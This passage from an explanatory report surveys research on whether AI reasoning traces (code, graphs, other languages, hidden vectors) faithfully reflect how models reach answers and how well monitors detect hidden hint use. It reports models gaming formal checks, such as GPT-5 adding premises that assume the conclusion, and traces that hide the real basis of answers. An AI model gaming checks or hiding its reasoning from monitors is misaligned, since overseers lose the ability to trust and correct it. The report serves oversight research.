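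To test faithfulness, the researchers had the models write an answer after the graph and compared it with the result of executing the graph. Training rewarded the models when the two agreed. On the computer-generated problems, the accuracy of the stated and executed answers ended up differing by only 0.2 percentage points. But when the researchers edited the graphs, the stated answer matched the graph's result both before and after the edit in only 48.2% of cases. Agreement between a trace and an answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer depends on the trace, even when developers have trained the model to make them agree.

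Senatorov and colleagues tested Qwen3 4B on grade-school problems with arithmetic symbols redefined in the prompt. For instance, a + b might mean a + b − 2, so 3 + 4 would be 5. Executing the model's graphs under the new definitions gave the right answer 44.29% of the time, but the model's stated answers were right only 0.20% of the time. The stated answers matched the answers to the original problems 42.0% of the time. Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model had memorized those answers and was not using its graph.

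A separate check suggested that many of the original problems were in the model's training data, which is some evidence for memorization. But the graph also gives the original answer if its symbols have their usual meanings. The model might have worked through the graph using those meanings instead of the new definitions, in which case it used the trace but executed it wrongly. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, a user who saw the well-formed graph beside the stated answer would wrongly assume that the answer followed from the graph under the rules in the prompt.

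### Solving the problem before formalizing it

A program can determine an answer completely and still contain none of the reasoning that found it. Suppose that Ann, Bob and Cy have to sit in chairs numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. Here is a program that searches for a solution:

```
from itertools import permutations
for ann, bob, cy in permutations([1, 2, 3]):
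    if ann < bob and cy != 1:
        print(ann, bob, cy)
        break
```

And here is one that doesn't:

```
print(1, 2, 3)
```

Suppose one program works out the solution to a seating puzzle, and a second only prints the finished seating plan. The output is the same, and in both cases the program causes it. But if a model wrote the second program, it must have solved the puzzle outside the program.

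*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026), which uses this seating puzzle to explain its definitions, measured how often that happens. The researchers gave three reasoning models scheduling problems, logic puzzles and a block-stacking task, and told them to write a program that would find the solution and not to solve the problem themselves while thinking. AI judges then labeled 2,000 responses, each a prose reasoning trace followed by a program.

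The models did much of the solving anyway. In 85% of the traces, they tried out or ruled out particular values, and in 77% these passages contained a complete answer. Usually this had no visible effect on the program. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, the judges found that 91% searched for the answer independently. The other 163 took at least part of it from the trace:

| How the program used the trace's answer | Programs |
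|---|---|
| Printed it without computing anything | 47 |
| Computed an answer, with some decisions from the trace already written in | 88 |
| Searched in an order chosen to reach the trace's answer | 28 |

Forty of the 47 programs that only printed an answer came from one model on one scheduling task in Python, so this behaviour may be uncommon elsewhere.

The difference between the two kinds of program matters most when the model's reasoning is wrong. When the trace had reached a wrong answer, all 19 programs that printed that answer were wrong, while 32% of the 84 independent programs got the right one. Another 37 of the 84 produced the same wrong answer as the trace, possibly because the model had misunderstood the problem before it started either the trace or the program. When the trace was right, every program that printed its answer passed, so testing the output couldn't distinguish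 the two kinds.

The formal language affected how much solving the models did in prose. On the meeting-planning task, this solving took up 38% of the average trace when they wrote the program in Python and about 18% when they wrote it in Z3, where the programmer states the constraints and a solver searches for a solution. In Python, the model has to design the search itself, which may lead it to try out solutions.

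Telling the models more firmly not to solve the problem reduced the behaviour by only about a quarter. Hiding the numbers cut the amount of solving in the traces by 97% with no loss of accuracy. In John's case, the question would say that he writes D1 pages a day and has N1 books of L1 pages each. The program would receive the real values only when it ran, so it could not simply print a ready-made answer. Amonkar and colleagues tested this with two models on two scheduling tasks, where the values are easy to separate from the rest of the problem. Hiding values would be harder in a question like the one about the pear, where the model has to supply the facts.

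### What a reader can check in code

A reader can test a program by changing an input and running it again, which doesn't work for prose. If John's three books become four, the program should return 80 days. If it still returns 60, the answer was hard-coded. The reader doesn't have to trust the model's description of the program or guess which steps mattered.

Formal checks can also find errors in a model's prose. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) describes a system that converts an AI agent's explanation of code into a formal representation and checks it with program analysis tools. The system confirmed the agent's reasoning in 13 of 20 cases about variables used before they had a value, and it caught 6 of 8 wrong judgements about whether two programs do the same thing. These samples are small, but they suggest that a model can reason in words first and still get some of the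 benefit of formal notation.

Code is much less informative about why a model did something. A program that deletes a log file looks the same whether the aim was to free disk space or hide evidence. Python has no instruction for "I'm not sure about this" or "the user seems to want this answer". A model can write such things in a comment, but the program runs identically if the comment is false or missing. An agent's code is often also its action, so a monitor that watches the agent's actions will already have seen it. Any further evidence about intent has to come from the text around the code.

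Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, found two cases in which a model's prose revealed a problem that its formal proof did not. They had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems into Lean, a formal language, and prove them there. Lean's software checks every step of a proof but, like any solver, can't check the translation.

One problem could be solved only with an extra rule connecting a victory at a place to a victory at an event held there. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that reading a premise as being about the event "would make the theorem trivial", but it used that reading anyway, and Lean accepted the proof. A second problem asked about a design by Max, which DeepSeek-R1 translated as a design that Max adores. Its prose trace mentioned the change and concluded that the answer was uncertain, but its final answer was "true", when the correct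 answer was "false". An AI judge checking the translations missed the error.

Kim and colleagues looked for signs that models were distorting their translations to make proofs work. When one model did the whole task, such cases were rare and showed no systematic pattern, even when the prompt encouraged them. The models mostly reported that they couldn't find a proof. More problems appeared when the researchers fixed the translation first and asked for the proof separately. GPT-5 then added premises in 107 of 909 attempts, and more than half of the additions assumed the conclusion. Software can catch this by comparing the fixed translation with the version used in the proof. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the fixed translation, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise in the original translation. Comparing versions can't catch that error because there is no earlier version.

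No published study appears to have measured whether people or AI monitors detect the same misbehaviour better in code traces or in prose traces. The closest evidence comes from two studies with other aims. Amonkar and colleagues' judge agreed with a human on 38 of 40 programs about how much of the answer came from the trace, but the judge could compare the prose with the program, and the human had seen the judge's evidence. Kim and colleagues' missed translation is a single case. Until a study compares code and prose directly, with the controls described earlier, the claim that code is easier to oversee rests on being able to run and test programs, which helps with wrong calculations but not with hidden motives.

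## Reasoning in different human languages

Comparing two human languages changes the medium, but the model still carries out the reasoning itself, because no interpreter can run English or Swahili. The main difficulty is that models have been trained far more in English than in most other languages.

### Getting a model to reason in a chosen language

The obvious way to get a model to reason in a particular language is to ask it to. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a line such as "Bitte denken Sie immer auf Deutsch" (please always think in German) to questions in German. Models often ignored such requests and reasoned in English. The researchers therefore also tried writing the first sentence of the trace themselves, stating in German that the model would now think in German, and had the model continue from there.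 They call this "prompt hacking". It works because language models tend to continue a text in the language it is already in.

Zhao and colleagues scored compliance by splitting each trace into sentences, identifying each sentence's language with software, and calculating the share in the requested language. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, calculated the share of traces that matched the requested language. If the requested language is Swahili and eight of a trace's ten sentences are in Swahili, the trace scores 80% on the first measure and probably counts as a full match on the second. Both measures are approximate, partly because a line of algebra looks much the same in any language.

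Zhao and colleagues tested eight open models on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions in 15 languages. Six were smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model, a process called distillation. The other two came from the Qwen3 series. Here is the accuracy of one model of each kind, with compliance in brackets:

| Language | R1-Qwen-32B, asked | R1-Qwen-32B, trace started | Qwen3-14B, asked | Qwen3-14B, trace started |
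|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78% (96%) | 80% (96%) | 77% (96%) | 71% (96%) |
| French | 73% (5%) | 75% (97%) | 72% (1%) | 64% (94%) |
| Bengali | 54% (17%) | 49% (91%) | 69% (0%) | 52% (91%) |
| Swahili | 38% (40%) | 35% (94%) | 48% (2%) | 24% (96%) |
| Yoruba | 28% (20%) | 25% (94%) | 42% (7%) | 20% (91%) |

Starting the trace in the target language raised compliance sharply in every language except English, where it was already high. The effect on accuracy varied by model and language. R1-Qwen-32B lost nothing in French and three points in Yoruba, while Qwen3-14B lost eight points in French and 22 in Yoruba. All eight models became less accurate in both Swahili and Yoruba. When their traces were started in Yoruba, six of the eight scored no better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

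Qwen3-14B also lost six points in English, where it was reasoning in English either way, so some of the loss may come from the added sentence rather than the change of language. The largest model, R1-Llama-70B, improved in several languages when it complied, for instance from 65% to 75% in Hindi and from 68% to 79% in Spanish.

### Harder questions

The cost is clearer on difficult problems. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to translate problems from AIME, the mathematics competition mentioned earlier, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, into ten languages. They combined these with MGSM, a set of grade-school maths problems in the same languages. Then they tested six distilled R1 and Skywork models with the same two methods. Averaged over 11 languages, the results for the two largest models were:

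| Model and questions | Matching traces, asked | Matching traces, trace started | Accuracy, asked | Accuracy, trace started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-32B, grade-school maths | 94.0% | 98.8% | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| R1-Qwen-32B, science | 42.3% | 96.6% | 40.3% | 33.4% |
| R1-Qwen-32B, competition maths | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
| Skywork-32B, grade-school maths | 83.1% | 98.6% | 75.4% | 71.9% |
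| Skywork-32B, science | 32.8% | 94.7% | 53.6% | 39.8% |
| Skywork-32B, competition maths | 32.9% | 95.8% | 44.8% | 29.6% |

R1-Qwen-32B could reason in the requested language on grade-school maths without losing accuracy, but on competition maths it got a third fewer answers right. Skywork-32B, the most accurate of the six models, also got about a third fewer right. Reasoning in English generally gave the best results on competition maths, even when the question was in another language.

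When R1-Qwen-32B ignored a request on these problems, it nearly always reasoned in English or Chinese, the two most common languages in its training. Asked in French to think in French, it used English about 97% of the time. Asked in Japanese to think in Japanese, it used Chinese about 80% of the time, according to the detection software. But it followed requests for Russian almost perfectly. The amount of training text can't easily explain why the model reasoned in Russian but not in French.

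Qi and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by training the 7-billion-parameter R1 model on 100 worked maths solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. GPT-4o mini had translated these from the full-sized R1's solutions. The share of matching traces rose to nearly 100% for Thai and Telugu and about 80% for Japanese, but accuracy fell on all three sets of questions. With 250 examples, accuracy recovered only slightly and stayed far below the original model's, and the matching rate sometimes dropped.

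A model can learn very quickly to write in Telugu, but a few hundred examples don't teach it to reason well in it. The experiment was small and used translated solutions, and it doesn't show whether much more training would close the gap.

### Swapping traces between languages

A model that gets a Telugu question wrong might have produced a bad trace or failed to use a good one. Zhao and colleagues separated these possibilities by swapping traces between languages. They had R1-Qwen-14B solve the 250 grade-school maths problems in each of 11 languages, with the trace started in the language of the question. Then they paired the question in one language with the trace from another and asked the model to answer immediately.

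| Language of the trace | English question | Chinese question | German question | Telugu question | Swahili question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 86% | 70% | 85% | 85% |
| Chinese | 87% | 87% | 74% | 87% | 87% |
| German | 84% | 85% | 68% | 81% | 83% |
| Telugu | 41% | 40% | 32% | 38% | 37% |
| Swahili | 33% | 34% | 30% | 28% | 26% |

Accuracy depends mostly on the trace. Accuracy on Telugu questions rose from 38% to 87% with Chinese traces, while accuracy on Chinese questions fell from 87% to 40% with Telugu traces. The model can evidently take an answer from a trace in almost any language, and its trouble with Telugu is in producing a good trace.

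The language of the question matters too. The model did worst on German questions, even when it reasoned in English or Chinese, but it did well on English questions when it reasoned in German. It may have had trouble stating its final answers in German in the form the scoring software expected. Poor knowledge of German is an unlikely cause, because the model almost certainly knows German at least as well as Telugu.

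The swap has two limitations. A finished trace usually contains the answer, so the model may only have to copy it, and the 87% would then mainly measure how often the Chinese traces reached the right answer. Each trace also began from a question in its own language, so a bad Telugu trace could mean that the model reasons badly in Telugu or that it misunderstood the question.

Zhao and colleagues also translated the traces into English with Google Translate before swapping them. They report that this usually raised accuracy for Swahili and Telugu traces, and they suggest that models make better use of English even when the content is the same. Their figures show this improvement only for Swahili traces, where it ranged from zero to three percentage points. For Telugu traces, translation lowered accuracy with ten of the 11 question languages, typically by about four points, or ten answers out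 of 250. These effects are small, which suggests that the weak traces contained bad reasoning that translation could not fix.

### Are traces in other languages more faithful?

In one of their perturbation tests on these maths problems, the same researchers changed a number in the last sentence of the trace. For example, a trace about John's three books might correctly reach 1,200 pages at 20 pages a day, then end with 70 days instead of 60. If the model answers 70, it has copied the wrong number.

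| Model | Copied the wrong number, English | Copied the wrong number, ten other languages |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56% | 46% to 71% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 26% | 28% to 63% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 12% | 40% to 61% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 52% | 33% to 65% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 24% | 7% to 56% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 3% to 10% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely more on their traces in languages other than English, which they treat as a sign of greater faithfulness. The difference from English is large for R1-Qwen-32B, and R1-Qwen-14B shows it in every language except Telugu. The other models don't show it consistently. When reasoning in Chinese, R1-Llama-70B was least likely to copy the wrong number, and the smaller models copied it about as often in English as in other languages.

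Even for R1-Qwen-32B, there are at least two other explanations. The model may detect mistakes better in English, such as the claim that 1,200 pages at 20 a day take 70 days. Or it may have memorized answers to the original English problems, which have been public for years.

A second test helps to choose between these explanations. When the researchers removed the last third of each trace, R1-Qwen-32B's accuracy fell by 26 percentage points in English, 30 in German, 21 in French and 14 in Chinese. The English drop was larger than the French and Chinese ones, but it should have been unusually small if the model relied less on its English traces or already knew the English answers. Better error correction in English is therefore the most likely explanation, although removing a third of a trace is a crude test.

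Treating the copied number as a sign of faithfulness is also a problem, because all the earlier steps of the altered trace still lead to 60. A model that answers 60 has followed most of the trace and rejected one sentence, while a model that answers 70 has followed the last sentence and ignored the rest. Garcia found the same habit of following the last sentence in small models reading worked solutions, and it is little evidence of whether the reasoning steps produced the answer.

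The Qwen3 models' results are harder to explain. These models rarely copied the wrong number in any language, and Zhao and colleagues suspect the problems were in their training data. But removing the last third of the trace cut Qwen3-14B's accuracy in English by 75 points, which shouldn't happen if the model had memorized the answers. The models may state the answer several times near the end of a trace, in which case changing one sentence would leave the other copies intact.

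In Telugu, removing the last third of the trace raised R1-Qwen-32B's accuracy from about 18% to 40%. The model had apparently been abandoning correct answers, or losing track of them, later in the trace. A perturbation test can't measure faithfulness well in a language where the model is this weak, because there are too few correct answers for the perturbation to change.

### Mixed languages and restricted scripts

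Models sometimes switch languages in the middle of a reasoning trace without being told to. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model is asked how many of the first hundred positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The model works out in English that these integers must be multiples of 60, lists the multiples in Chinese, then returns to English for the answer.

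Wang and colleagues measured mixing by the entropy of the languages in a set of traces. If p is the share of lines in each language, entropy is:

H = −Σ p log p

In one study, researchers gave reasoning models logic puzzles in six languages, about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, and school and university exam questions in 15 languages. Models mixed languages most when the question was in neither English nor Chinese, and more on harder questions. The researchers measured mixing by entropy, which is zero when every line of the reasoning is in the same language and rises as the lines spread more evenly over several. For the distilled R1-Llama-70B, entropy was 0.11 on elementary mathematics, 0.32 on high-school mathematics and 0.39 on college mathematics. The final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question.

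To test whether mixing languages helps, the researchers controlled which scripts a model could use by blocking every token from outside the permitted script while it wrote its trace. Scripts are easier to control than languages because languages that share a script, such as English and French, have many tokens in common, while Hindi and English have almost none. Controlling the script is less precise, though, since a model restricted to the Latin alphabet can still choose between English, French and Spanish.

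On the logic puzzles, three distilled R1 models did better on Arabic, Hindi and Japanese questions when they had to reason in the Latin alphabet or in Chinese characters, and worst when they had to use the question's own script. Restricting the trace to the Latin alphabet raised accuracy on Hindi questions by 44% to 115% of its original level. For English, French and Chinese questions, the question's own script worked about as well as no restriction, and switching scripts lowered accuracy.

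Mixing may therefore help a model that would otherwise reason in a language it handles badly, but Hindi questions seem to benefit from the move to a stronger language, and the mixing itself may add nothing. The best results for Hindi came from using a single foreign script throughout. Allowing both the Latin alphabet and Chinese characters was no better than allowing only one, and adding the question's own script made results worse. DeepSeek reported a small loss of accuracy when it rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, while another group found that unmixed answers were more accurate on logic problems.

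Wang and colleagues also used the logit lens, a technique that takes the internal vector at a given layer and finds the token the model would be most likely to write if it stopped computing there. When R1-Llama-70B worked on Hindi questions, most of these tokens were in the Latin alphabet, and Devanagari, the script of Hindi, appeared only in the last few layers. As the puzzles got harder, Latin tokens became more common both inside the model and in its traces. Across three models and two question languages, the correlation between how common a script was inside the model and how common it was in the traces ranged from 0.72 to 0.92 for the Latin alphabet and from 0.74 to nearly 1 for the question's own script.

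These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each rests on only seven levels of difficulty, and any two quantities that rise steadily with difficulty will correlate strongly. The final layers also produce the text, so some agreement between them and the trace is inevitable. The finding about Hindi is more informative, because it suggests that a model can write a trace in Hindi while its intermediate layers favour English words. Such a trace could still be faithful, because the model can represent an idea in an English-like form and then express the same idea in Hindi.

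### What happens as problems get harder

In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) tracked which language eight models reasoned in across four levels of difficulty, from school maths to olympiad and research-level problems. Five of the models were reasoning models. The questions were in eight languages, and each model was told to reason and answer in the language of the question.

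Some models complied at every level, as Phi-4-mini-reasoning did in English. Others never complied. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking wrote none of its traces for Arabic questions in Arabic, even on the easiest problems, though it did answer in Arabic. A third group drifted gradually, such as the 7-billion-parameter R1 model, whose traces for Russian questions went from 97.1% Russian on the easiest problems to 86.7% on the hardest. But in several other languages, the same model's compliance collapsed between the first level and the second:

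| Question language | Traces in that language, level 1 | Traces in that language, level 2 | Accuracy, level 1 | Accuracy, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% | 1.6% | 47.5% | 50.9% |
| Telugu | 99.2% | 11.7% | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| Swahili | 89.9% | 1.9% | 4.5% | 35.7% |

The model did better on harder problems, presumably because it had stopped reasoning in a language it was bad at. This also helps answer the question that the trace swap left open, because the model must have understood the harder Swahili problems reasonably well to solve over a third of them when it reasoned in another language. Misunderstanding the question is therefore unlikely to explain all of its failures in Swahili. The comparison isn't perfect, since school word problems may require more Swahili than university problems written largely in symbols.

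Shafique and Marchisio also let two of the models reason in whatever language they liked, while still requiring the answer in the user's language. The two models didn't reliably answer in that language. At the hardest level, the R1 model gave fewer than 90% of its answers in the right language for six of the eight languages, and Phi-4-mini-reasoning for seven. For the three models without reasoning training, the share of answers in the right language never dropped suddenly.

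Developers often compress a model by storing its weights at lower precision, which makes it cheaper to run. Depending on the model and the compression method, this also made reasoning traces more or less likely to stay in the requested language, and accuracy didn't always change in the same direction. Someone who has checked the original model would have to check the compressed version separately.

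### Comparison with people

Fluency complicates these comparisons, as it did the foreign-language experiments on people. Telugu speakers can do grade-school maths, so a model's poor results in Telugu are not evidence for linguistic determinism. The number experiments are a closer parallel, because people without number words struggle most when they have to remember a quantity, and reasoning in a language they know poorly does more harm to models' results on problems that need long reasoning. But a model that knows English can switch to it partway through a problem, as a bilingual person can.

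### An overseer who reads one language

Suppose a Telugu speaker wants to check a model's reasoning and reads no other language. She can follow the trace if the model reasons in Telugu, but it will contain more mistakes than English reasoning, which she can't check. On competition maths, R1-Qwen-32B got eight or nine more problems wrong in every hundred when it kept to the requested language. Telugu reasoning is worthwhile for her only if reading the trace helps her catch at least that many errors, or reveals something about the model's behaviour that she values more than the lost accuracy.

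Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed, but did not test, that readable traces help users. Zhao, Wang, Shafique and their colleagues didn't test this either. They measured the language of the trace and the accuracy of the answer, but did not ask a person or an AI monitor to find misbehaviour in a trace.

The alternative is to let the model reason in its best language and translate the trace for the human monitor. The swapping experiment gives this some indirect support. Machine translation into English changed the accuracy of the final answers by only a few points, so it must have preserved most of the mathematics. But a monitor looking for deception would have to trust the translator, and may depend on subtler things that translation could lose or tone down, such as a hesitant phrase or an ambiguous remark about the user.

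Most of these models switch to English when they ignore an instruction to reason in another language, so an overseer who reads only English is in a much better position. For that overseer, a model that disobeys a request to think in Swahili may be easier to monitor than one that obeys. But some models fall back on Chinese, and R1-Llama-70B's traces for Arabic puzzles combined Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese. An AI monitor that reads all four languages could follow such a trace more easily than most people could.

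Checking readability only on easy questions can also mislead overseers. The 7-billion-parameter R1 model wrote nearly all its traces in Telugu on school maths, but few of them on problems one level harder. A Telugu speaker who had tested the model only on school maths would be unable to read most of its traces on harder problems, where it depends most on written reasoning.

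## Reasoning partly or wholly outside text

A Telugu speaker can have a model's Chinese reasoning translated, but if the model reasons in internal vectors (long lists of numbers), there is no text to translate. Developers are interested in such designs because writing thousands of tokens takes a lot of time and computation, and because a word holds much less information than the vector the model computed to choose it.

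Ordinary models also do some reasoning without writing it down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that recent frontier models can use meaningless filler tokens to do extra computation before they answer, leaving no readable sign of it. Lanham and colleagues had tested an older model, which gained nothing from rows of dots. Reasoning outside text is therefore a matter of degree, and three designs do more of it. Models with continuous thoughts use vectors instead of written steps, so only the answer can be read. Looped models still write a chain of thought but do more computation before each token. Text diffusion models revise a whole block of text many times, and a reader normally sees only the final version.

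### Continuous thoughts

The software picks each token of an ordinary model's text using a vector from the last layer, then feeds the vector that stands for that token into the first layer. A model with continuous thoughts skips the choice of a token:

Ordinary model: next input = vector for the token chosen using h

Continuous thoughts: next input = g(h)

Here h is the vector from the last layer, and g either leaves it unchanged or applies a transformation learned in training. After a fixed number of these steps, often six, the model goes back to producing words. In the problem about John's three books, such a model could in principle carry the page count of 1,200 from one step to the next without writing it.

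Researchers usually train these models to imitate written reasoning. A method called Coconut starts training with written steps and gradually replaces them with vectors. Another, CODI, trains one model to solve each problem both with written steps and with vectors, and to have a similar internal state just before the answer in both cases.

### Detecting a hint without a written trace

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether a model becomes harder to monitor when it stops writing its steps. They compared four versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. One answered immediately, one wrote its steps, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, used continuous thoughts. SIM-CoT adds a second network during training that has to reconstruct each written step from the matching vector.

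On grade-school maths, CODI got 55.5% right and SIM-CoT 56.1%. Both were about six points behind the version that wrote its steps and 30 points ahead of the version that answered immediately. On commonsense questions, where writing steps had lowered accuracy, they got 66.4% and 64.4%, which was better than the version that wrote its steps but worse than the one that answered immediately.

The researchers then added a sentence in which the user suggested the right answer. They counted a model as using the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different answer without it. A wrong suggestion would have made monitoring too easy. The models rarely reached the same wrong answer on their own, so a match would usually have revealed that the model had used the hint. When the suggestion is right, a model that matches it may have found the answer itself.

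Some versions tended to ignore the hint, so Ferreira and colleagues trained all of them to follow it and saved copies that relied on it to different degrees. By the end, every version gave the suggested answer more than 90% of the time, while accuracy without hints had barely changed.

They scored monitors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case of hint use than to a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a monitor gives scores of 0.9 and 0.6 to two cases of hint use, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two cases without it. It ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold for raising an alarm, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor would raise in use.

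The simplest monitor flagged every answer that matched the hint, and scored between 0.56 and 0.74. Another was a general-purpose language model with instructions to look for hint use. The rest needed training on labelled examples. Some of these were language models that read the output, with or without words that the logit lens had decoded from the vectors. Others were probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations while it produced the answer. The paper's figures imply these average scores for the trained monitors, where "new" means a set of questions that the monitors were not trained on:

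| Model | What the monitor reads | Maths | New maths | Commonsense | New commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steps | Answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| No steps | Activations | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written steps | Steps and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written steps | Activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Answer and decoded vectors | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
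| CODI | Activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer and decoded vectors | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on how the model reasoned. On familiar maths questions, probes did about equally well on all four versions. Written steps helped the text monitors, but decoding the vectors recovered most of that advantage. On commonsense questions, the written steps didn't help.

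The two tasks differ because a model that used the hint often contradicted its own maths. In one case it calculated 16 / 20 × 100 = 80 and then answered 60. The last calculation disagreed with the answer in 79% of cases where a model used the hint and 4% of other cases. A commonsense question allows many plausible arguments, so the model could usually write something that supported the suggested option. The written steps did not include the chosen option in 26% of cases with hint use and 7% of other cases.

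To check this explanation, the researchers replaced the written steps in the commonsense cases of hint use with steps from other questions chosen at random. The text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82, so a mismatch does help it. However, steps about an unrelated question are probably easier to spot than a natural contradiction.

The monitor for the model with no steps scored 0.87 on maths even though its only inputs were the question, the hint and the answer. It had probably learned which questions were too hard for the model and predicted that the model used the hint on those. This is useful, but it is closer to predicting the model's behaviour from outside than finding evidence of what the model did in a particular case.

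The results for new commonsense questions also weaken the main conclusion. Probes scored 0.88 on the model without steps and 0.76 on the model with written steps, but lower on CODI (0.74) and SIM-CoT (0.53, close to guessing).

Another advantage of written steps in maths was that the monitor needed no training examples. The general-purpose language model scored about 0.88 by reading the equations, while the probes that matched this score had been trained on cases where researchers already knew whether the monitored model had used the hint. An overseer looking for a new kind of misbehaviour would have no such cases to train on, but could still notice something odd in a text.

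### Readable vectors may not explain the answer

The words decoded from a vector don't always make sense. In one of Ferreira and colleagues' maths problems, James delivers 600 newspapers, 198 to one district and 209 to another, and the question asks how many go to a third. SIM-CoT gave the right answer, 193, which was also the hint. The decoded steps included "1980-198=1710" and "198+100=278", neither of which is correct or part of the solution. For commonsense questions, the decoder produced the same uninformative phrase beginning with "People" for every vector.

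Decoded steps are weak evidence about how a model found its answer, even when they make sense. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, re-examined two patterns that earlier researchers had taken as signs of reasoning. Coconut's vectors seemed to hold several possible paths through a chain of linked facts and gradually narrow to the right one. CODI's vectors seemed to contain the intermediate numbers of a calculation.

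The researchers trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and added two controls. The first replaced the vectors with learned tokens that carried nothing forward from one step to the next. The second used Coconut's vectors but mixed up the order of the training stages.

Both patterns appeared in models that lacked the mechanism supposed to produce them. The control with learned tokens settled on the right path much as Coconut did. It also contained correct intermediate numbers more often than CODI, yet it solved only 26.4% of the arithmetic problems, compared with CODI's 41.8%. Readable numbers therefore didn't show how well the model was calculating.

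Aswal and colleagues then removed the vectors, or the control's learned tokens, and measured accuracy again:

| Model | Linked facts | After removal | Arithmetic | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, mixed training order | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Learned tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

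Coconut relied heavily on its vectors for arithmetic but didn't need them for linking facts, the task where they had seemed to show an orderly search. One model got better at arithmetic without them.

A model that does well without its vectors may still use them when they are present, since it may have more than one way to reach an answer. Aswal and colleagues tested this by strengthening the directions within each vector that most affected the model's error. On linked facts, this changed Coconut's answers significantly more often than strengthening random directions did. They therefore treat influence as a matter of degree and describe the vectors as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation".

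Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. They tested Coconut and CODI on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that a simple mathematical transformation could turn the vectors into good approximations of the internal states a model has when it writes out its steps. When they decoded the vectors into words, the top word was correct 38% of the time.

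They also edited the vectors and counted how often the answer changed. Removing all of them changed 10.7% of answers. Shifting one early vector towards the right answer changed up to 24.1%, so a single vector can steer the result. However, the researchers used the right answer to calculate the most effective edit, so its success doesn't show that anyone could read a line of reasoning in the vector.

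In the most revealing test, Chang and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from a different problem. The model's answer changed 95% of the time when they swapped the written steps, but only 2.5% of the time when they swapped the vectors. The vectors moved the answer towards the other problem's answer more often than the text did (48% against 30%), which Chang and colleagues interpret as the transfer of a plan. But the effect of swapping vectors was tiny, so the model must have been relying mostly on the question or on other internal computation.

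Chang and colleagues used what they had learned about the vectors to make small corrections while the models worked. This raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points on every maths set they tried. The largest gain, from 50.4% to 52.2%, is about 24 more correct answers on a test of 1,319 questions.

The two research teams agree that vectors can influence answers, but they disagree about how much a successful decoding shows. Aswal and colleagues have the better evidence on this question, because they checked whether the same patterns appeared in matched models without the mechanism. Chang and colleagues' main comparisons were with random guessing and with vectors they hadn't transformed.

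Probes need the same kind of control. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a looped model with 2.3 million parameters on a task where the input sometimes leaked the reward. Probes at every loop had a perfect AUROC of 1.0, but so did probes on the model before this training and probes given only the input. The probes could have succeeded by detecting the leak in the input, without picking up anything about how the model used it. Ferreira and colleagues' probes couldn't have used this shortcut, because every case they classified contained a hint. They could still have learned to recognize difficult questions, though.

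### Looped models

A looped model sends each token through the same layers several times before it writes the next one. Ouro-2.6B, an open model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally passes through them four times, so each token goes through 192 layers of computation. Other models loop only some of their layers. If T is the number of loops, the total depth is:

depth = layers used once + T × layers in the loop

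Looping adds computation without adding weights. The model still writes a chain of thought, but it can do more steps between one token and the next, which weakens Korbak and colleagues' argument that long reasoning has to pass through the text. Looping attracted wide attention in September 2026, when Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI had used it in part of GPT-6 Astra and that some safety experts were alarmed.

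The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka replied that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress a visible chain of thought. It adds hidden computation before each token, as adding more ordinary layers would. He expects that a model with more loops might write fewer intermediate steps, but that a larger ordinary model might too.

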